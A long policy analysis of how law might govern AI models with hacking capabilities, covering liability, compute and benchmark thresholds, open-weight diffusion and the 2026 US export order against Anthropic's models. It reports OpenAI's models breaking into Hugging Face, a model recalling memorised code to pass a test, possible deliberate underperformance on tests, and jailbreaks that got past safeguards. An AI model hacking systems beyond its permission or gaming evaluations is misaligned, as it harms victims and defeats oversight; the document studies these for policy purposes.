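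Civil law has a similar gap. An employer must pay for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if the employer was careful, but an AI model is not an employee. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil argues that a victim would therefore have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent, even though nobody has settled what reasonable care requires and the company holds the evidence. He proposes treating AI developers like keepers of wild animals, who must pay for the harm their animals do even if they were careful. This would make it easier for a victim to win compensation, but a small developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a large attack.

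Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers who did not build in reasonable safeguards could face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The developers' duty comes close to a possession rule, since it depends on what the agent can do as well as what it has done. But anyone could still develop such an agent, and much would depend on which safeguards courts consider reasonable.

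### Licences to hack back

The CFAA has no exception for victims. A company that breaks into an attacker's server to delete its own stolen files may be committing the same crime as the attacker.

Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but it never passed. It would have protected victims of cyberattacks from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and they could not have destroyed other people's data. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed something closer to a licence. His bill would let the president issue letters of marque to private operators who pursue cybercriminals. Governments once gave these commissions to private ships to attack enemy vessels. Under the bill,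 holders would have to post a security bond.

Supporters of letting private security companies hit back argue that the police cannot investigate most attacks and that these companies have the skills to help. But attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a company that hits back may damage a hospital or a small business. An American licence would also not protect the company under the law of the country where the target is.

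It can be hard to identify an attacker. After a break-in at Hugging Face, the company's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model responsible. They learned it was OpenAI's only when OpenAI told them, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

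## Can an AI capability be defined in law and kept from spreading?

Lawmakers need a way to identify dangerous models before they do any harm. Hugging Face had a related problem when it could not identify the model that attacked it. Nobody can inspect a file of model weights for the ability to break into a bank the way a laboratory can test a powder for morphine.

Lawmakers therefore rely on proxies, which are easier to measure than the danger itself. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes how proxies fail by covering too much or too little. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union built missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so they did not break the treaty. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules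 for digital music recorders but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later held that an early MP3 player fell outside the rules because it copied its music from a computer.

A proxy can still be worth using. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but police can enforce it much more easily than an order to "drive safely". The LawAI paper recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text and review the rule often.

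### Four ways to define a dangerous model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

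Developers can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation is to multiply the model's parameters (its weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 9 × 10^24 operations if it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, just below the European threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 if it is trained on 20 trillion, which is above the threshold.

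But two models trained with similar compute can have very different skills. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai said that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the main run (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.2 never took full control of a target program, while GLM-5.3 did so in 4 of 100 tasks (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Post-training also uses compute, so a regulator who counted all of it would have seen a larger total for GLM-5.3, but that total would not have shown that the model had learned to write exploits.

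A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods each year halve the compute needed for a given capability, one that first took 10^26 operations would take 6.25 × 10^24 four years later, which is below both thresholds.

Lawmakers could instead use measured performance, which is closer to what they care about. But a model can't be tested until it has been trained, and by then its developer already has the capability. The result also depends heavily on the test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

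Even a single test can produce a misleading score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with Britain's AISI. CAISI (2026) reports a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tracks progress through several stages of an attack. But Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best models reached it in 20 tasks on average. A legal threshold of 30 percent would therefore cover a model that completed no attacks in the test.

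Models can also score well by remembering answers. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the recalled code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could instead train a model to do badly on a known test. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, and the United States now uses a classified test.

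A definition based on intended purpose would miss most general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Chinese security company 360 said that Tulongfeng, its system for finding software flaws, matched Anthropic's Mythos, though nobody has independently verified this. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3, a general coding model, gained its hacking skills through broader training. A law covering only models designed for hacking would apply to Tulongfeng but probably miss GLM-5.3.

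A law could also name particular models, which would leave little doubt about what it covers when it is passed. But Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after about two months, and anyone with the weights can modify a model and rename it. Chemists can identify the salts of a listed drug, but there is no agreed test for how much a model must change before it counts as a different one.

The best option is probably to use compute to decide which models must be tested, then use the test results to decide which ones the law restricts. The European Commission can already designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above that threshold.

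### The same weights can be harmless or dangerous

Even if a regulator finds a good test, its result applies only to the model as the testers set it up, and a user may set it up differently.

Safeguards are the simplest example. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's models. Anthropic published the study and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. But CAISI also found that the safeguards of another model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

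Tools matter as well. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes from the whole system, including the software that directs the model and the freedom it has to act. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has an interest in the matter because it recommends more spending on AI for cyber attack and defence, but Anthropic's tests support the argument. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. They had a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, at a cost of $20.40, according to Kumari.

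Running more copies of a model also makes a user more likely to succeed at an attack. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With 22 copies it is about 90 percent. One success in ten is a very rough estimate of the true rate, and failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders. But a regulator who considered only a single copy's 90 percent failure rate would underestimate what a criminal could do with 22 copies.

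A law on hosted access can take account of all this, for example by letting a customer use a model only with safeguards and no more than ten agents at a time. People who have the weights choose their own settings, so a law on weights has to assume the most dangerous setup a holder could afford.

### How capabilities spread

A capability spreads most easily when its developer publishes the weights, which nobody can then recall, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*. A government can still act just before publication. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to complete safety checks. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline its developer, Moonshot AI, had set for releasing the weights.

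Thieves can also copy weights, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. People trusted with the weights can leak them too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

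A competitor can reproduce some of a model's skills without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House complained of secret foreign distillation campaigns but said the resulting models did not match the originals' full performance. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models on exploits. Developers can look for customers who send a suspicious number of questions, but a patient competitor could spread the questions over many accounts.

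Finally, other developers can reach the same capability independently, and it usually becomes cheaper to use. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices. A law that relies on cost to keep criminals away from a capability will therefore weaken even if nobody steals or publishes anything.

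### Where law can intervene

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, because they are physical and few companies can make them. The United States requires licences to export the most advanced ones to China. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls do more to slow new developers than to stop people from using weights they already have.

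Many users rent chips from cloud providers, which know who is paying and roughly how much computing each customer uses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Providers can also stop hosting a model, but this does not affect anyone running it on their own machines.

Developers are easier to supervise because few companies can train a frontier model. Biden's 2023 order required them to report who had the weights of their most powerful models and how those weights were protected, which was a small step towards a register like the one for machine guns. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that existing American laws could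 not support a full licensing system, so Congress would probably need to pass a new law.

Hosted access gives the most control, and the Commerce Department used that control in June 2026 when it required a licence for foreigners to use two Anthropic models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

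The Biden administration had tried to control weights directly. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries had broad exceptions. The rule also limited chip exports to most of the world.

The rule excluded published weights, because American export law generally does not cover software that anyone can get. A developer could therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to post them online for everybody. Most of the requirements would have taken effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the government never tested whether such a control could work. The administration said the rule would stifle innovation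 and damage relations with other countries.

Published weights remain the largest gap. The White House's voluntary review reportedly covers only closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Lawfare reports that in 2026 some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Just Security objects that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check every user, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but favours requiring developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a requirement would have the most effect before publication, when a developer can still withhold the model.

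### How long does a capability stay exclusive?

Even without a law, a new capability takes time to reach open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated the delay by matching leading open models with closed models that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates. The open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

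Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put the first comparable open-weight model between August and November 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, the capability was unavailable to the public for between four and five months.

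Anthropic was the only holder for a much shorter time, since AISI saw a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. The 4 to 7 months is how long a few closed developers keep a capability to themselves, and one developer's lead may last only weeks.

The answer also changes with the definition of the capability:

| Capability | Closed model | Open-weight match | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
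| Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| At least one complete run of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 3 months | CAISI |
| Complete exploits in 12 to 14 percent of attempts | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 4 months | Kumari |

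A newer estimate is at the longer end. The research organisation Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that GLM-5.3's score matches those of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview, despite their similar results on ExploitBench. For AI capabilities in general, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025.

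AISI's figure comes from two open-weight models and simulated networks without active defenders. AISI warns that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the April 2026 jump. If the same gap applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, open-weight models could solve AISI's harder Zero Energy network between January and April 2027.

The figure also leaves out the time before release. If a developer first uses a model internally for three months, the total becomes 7 to 10 months. The comparison excludes models that developers never release. Theft could make the period much shorter, and it could become longer if developers stopped publishing weights, for example because of China's draft export ban.

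### Is a few months' delay worth having?

AISI calls the gap "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the software's owners fixed a flaw by August, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could no longer use it against anyone who had installed the update.

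That last condition is demanding. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain's NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take offline any systems they cannot update. Many will be slower. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. The $20.40 exploit started from public information of this kind.

Opponents argue that possession rules are pointless if everyone can download the capability a few months later, since a licensing office could spend those months deciding who qualifies. The rules could also hurt defenders who are not on the approved list. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics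 in a week, faster than a hospital can.

For hacking, the delay seems worth having if defenders get access immediately and use the time to fix vulnerabilities. A rule could also repeat the delay by restricting each new generation of models as the previous one spreads, but it would need a gatekeeper that can decide in weeks. The case for delay is weaker for surveillance, because people cannot install an update that protects them from a government that reads all their messages. A six-month delay would help them only if legislators used it to restrict what the government may do.

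## Who decides today which organisations may use the most capable models?

Developers make most of these decisions. A frontier model usually starts out on computers its developer owns or rents, so the developer chooses the first customers, and outsiders generally have no legal right to be among them. In 2026 the US government began to take part in the choice. It blocked two models for almost three weeks, then set up a review process with secret rules.

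### The developers' own programmes

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which it launched the same day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

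Partners use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software or in open-source code and running test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, it charges $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model.

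This is a sensible way to ration access, because fixing one widely used program protects everyone who uses it. But it excludes most defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners were about one in a thousand of them. On 6 October Anthropic introduced a larger programme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for.

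OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, mainly changes how often a model refuses requests. Ordinary safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into refusals. According to OpenAI, organisations in the Daybreak Blue tier get fewer refusals from several models for verified defensive work, such as analysing malware, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them. Daybreak Red relaxes Astra's safeguards too, and gives access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models for tasks such as authorised test attacks. Red requires a separate approval and stronger identity checks, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

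OpenAI says it considers who the applicant is, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An earlier version of its terms, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, stated that "approval is not automatic" and limited access to internal security work, so customers could not build products on it. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, but SiliconANGLE reports that they cannot use it to look for weak points in live systems that people depend on.

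These programmes therefore limit who holds the capability and how they use it. The companies can enforce both limits because they host the models. However, they also have commercial interests. A developer could help its own security business by refusing a rival security company, and an applicant who suspects this has little way to prove it. Reddie (2026) similarly argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that private companies become gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their incentives do not necessarily match the public's.

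### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and Business Standard carried its report.

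Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, Anthropic switched off both for everyone, because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

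The public learned the government's reasons mostly from people outside the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls.

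Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the problem sound much smaller. It says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, less capable ones such as GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

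If these results are right, blocking Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion and ran the tests itself, but most of the models are publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's prompts could repeat the tests on those. The results also might not settle the matter, because they bear on only one of the two standards that *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes. A government could restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, which is in effect the standard Anthropic argued for, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too.

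Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the broader standard, because a government that waits for proof that a capability is new may act only after the capability has spread. The standard is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. Applied consistently, the standard would have required the government to restrict GPT-5.5 as well. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

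On 26 June, Lutnick partly reversed the order. Reddie quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a government-approved list of organisations in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense under a possession rule, because Commerce knew who would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open an account to use Fable 5.

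The Commerce Department lifted both controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's jailbreak technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made several commitments, some of which have little to do with the jailbreak. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's post adds that it will give officials earlier access to important models, and computing power for their research.

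### Is using a hosted model an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited in his letter. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations concerns exports that could help foreign military intelligence.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, though usually for exports to specific customers. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

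Section 4817 gives the method some support, because it expressly lets Commerce impose interim controls by informing a person that a licence is required. But the controls must cover technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. It is unclear whether officials had done this for anything that covers Anthropic's models.

Section 744.22 is a worse fit because it covers military-intelligence uses and users linked to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the letter applied it to foreigners from every country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to serve a hospital in France or a Canadian student in Boston. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

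Even if Commerce has the authority to control the models, it still has to show that Anthropic exports them, by sending them abroad or by releasing them to foreign nationals in the United States, which the deemed export rule treats as an export. Fable 5 users receive the model's answers but not its weights.

Harvard Law Review gives several reasons to doubt that this counts as releasing the model. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that theoretical access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

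A bill in Congress also suggests that the law has a gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The evidence is modest, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubts about powers the government may already have.

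The government could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model through distillation, without the weights, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But if releasing object code is not a deemed export even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it, it is hard to see why every conversation with a model should be a deemed export because distillation is possible.

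Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they already control some hacking tools. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user a working exploit, that answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic has clearly released it.

However, most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of it, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves rather than any particular kind of answer.

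The government's case is strongest for the model weights. If a foreign employee of Anthropic can handle them directly, the company has probably released them to that person. But a rule limited to the weights would not affect ordinary customers, and Rozenshtein points out that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government's other legal options are also doubtful. It could have put model weights on its published list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had abandoned the Biden rule that did so. The government has already relied on the emergency law behind most American sanctions to block some cloud services to Russia, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from that law, and an AI model's answers arguably qualify.

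Export law therefore probably covers the weights and perhaps some answers, but the case for applying it to all use of a hosted model looks weak. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, partly on this ground. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge is now less likely to decide the question.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several departments 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework for giving the government early access to models that pass a threshold.

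Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March. The developer can ask the government to test it, and the director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, so that release could happen by 31 March. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model before the public, but the order does not specify how much earlier.

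Each of these steps is optional for the developer. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days, and that the cut to 30 was a compromise between officials worried about security and others who opposed regulation.

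The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, only the purpose of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are much smaller than Glasswing's launch partners, as organisations that might need covered models. But the order leaves officials free to prefer large technology companies, or companies they like.

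Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply chain risk. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a company that officials kept off the list could not rely on the order in court.

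Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece, accuses the administration of bypassing its own order to use "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The criticism is fair on policy grounds, but the Commerce letter did not contradict the order's text. Section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. A developer that follows the voluntary process could therefore still receive an export control letter.

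Developers can decline to take part in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers do so, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

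### The secret framework

The government influenced access before the framework existed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI, as it prepared GPT-5.6, to limit the initial release to vetted partners. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the latest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

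In late July, it was still unclear whether the White House's coming framework for reviewing frontier models would be truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

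Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays details that Axios got from three unnamed people. They said that the framework covers only closed models, that the government tests them in secure environments, and that both the test and the framework are classified. They also said that it limits developers' own employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review, which would be an important restriction if correct. But this account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check it against the framework.

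De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but argues that the process needs published thresholds, deadlines and accountability. Without these, she argues, companies depend on their relationships with officials. She also disputes the claim that security requires secrecy. Officials could publish a rough threshold for AI models and keep the detailed hacking tests secret, just as export rules on encryption specified which key lengths were controlled while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

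More than two months later, the framework was still unpublished. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently does not stop all such sharing, since Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release.

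Good evidence supports calling the arrangement licensing. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers have also seen what can happen to a company that resists. De Mooy thinks developers probably comply because refusing would be worse for them.

But a licensing law makes it illegal to act without a licence, and no general American law does this for AI models. Anthropic faced such a requirement for 18 days in June, under an order that applied only to it. The framework works more like a request backed by the threat of another punishment. This gives the government much of the power of a licensing office without the duties that a licensing statute would normally impose. Its control is less reliable, though, because a developer that doesn't expect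 the government to carry out the threat can release its model anyway.

### Voluntary promises and pending bills

On 29 September Trump and leaders of six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. CNA reports that officials met representatives of the companies on 3 December to set dates.

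By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce by that date a process for checking, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

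These commitments concern how developers supervise their own models, and the published milestones do not cover who else may use them. The commitments could still help with developers' internal use of models, which customer lists do not show. An outside auditor could notice that staff were running a model without safeguards or that the model was attacking other companies. How much this achieves will depend on what auditors may see and whether they can tell anyone outside the company. The White House statement that CNA quotes does not cover either point.

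Congress could give the government a formal power to intervene. In July, Republican and Democratic lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

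The bill would solve one legal problem from June, because the department would no longer need to treat answering a question as an export. It would also let the government act before a system caused harm. But almost any frontier model might be capable of catastrophic harm in the wrong setup, so the bill's definition and procedure would matter more than the power itself. A shutdown order would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

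Other proposals focus on testing. De Mooy reports that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The Congressional Research Service mentions the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of some models before deployment. The present arrangement is not based on either proposal.

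Anthropic wants Congress to act too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party two days before Lutnick's letter. Rozenshtein adds that Amodei supported letting the government block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. So the government and Anthropic agree that officials should sometimes be able to stop a release, but disagree about the evidence officials need and the rules they must follow.

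### How fair are the gatekeepers?

A gatekeeper should have legal authority for its decisions, publish its criteria, explain refusals and let people challenge them. The present gatekeepers mostly fail these tests:

| Decision | Legal basis | Published criteria | Reasons | Right to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rejects a customer | Freedom to choose its customers | General factors only | No general duty to give any | Rarely any in court |
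| Commerce requires a licence, as in June | Export law, with doubtful reach over hosted use | None for AI models | None in the letter | Appeal within Commerce if it refuses a licence, and narrow court review |
| NSA designates a covered model | Executive order | None, because the test is classified | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | None under the order |
| Officials help choose trusted partners | Executive order | None | No duty to give any | None under the order |

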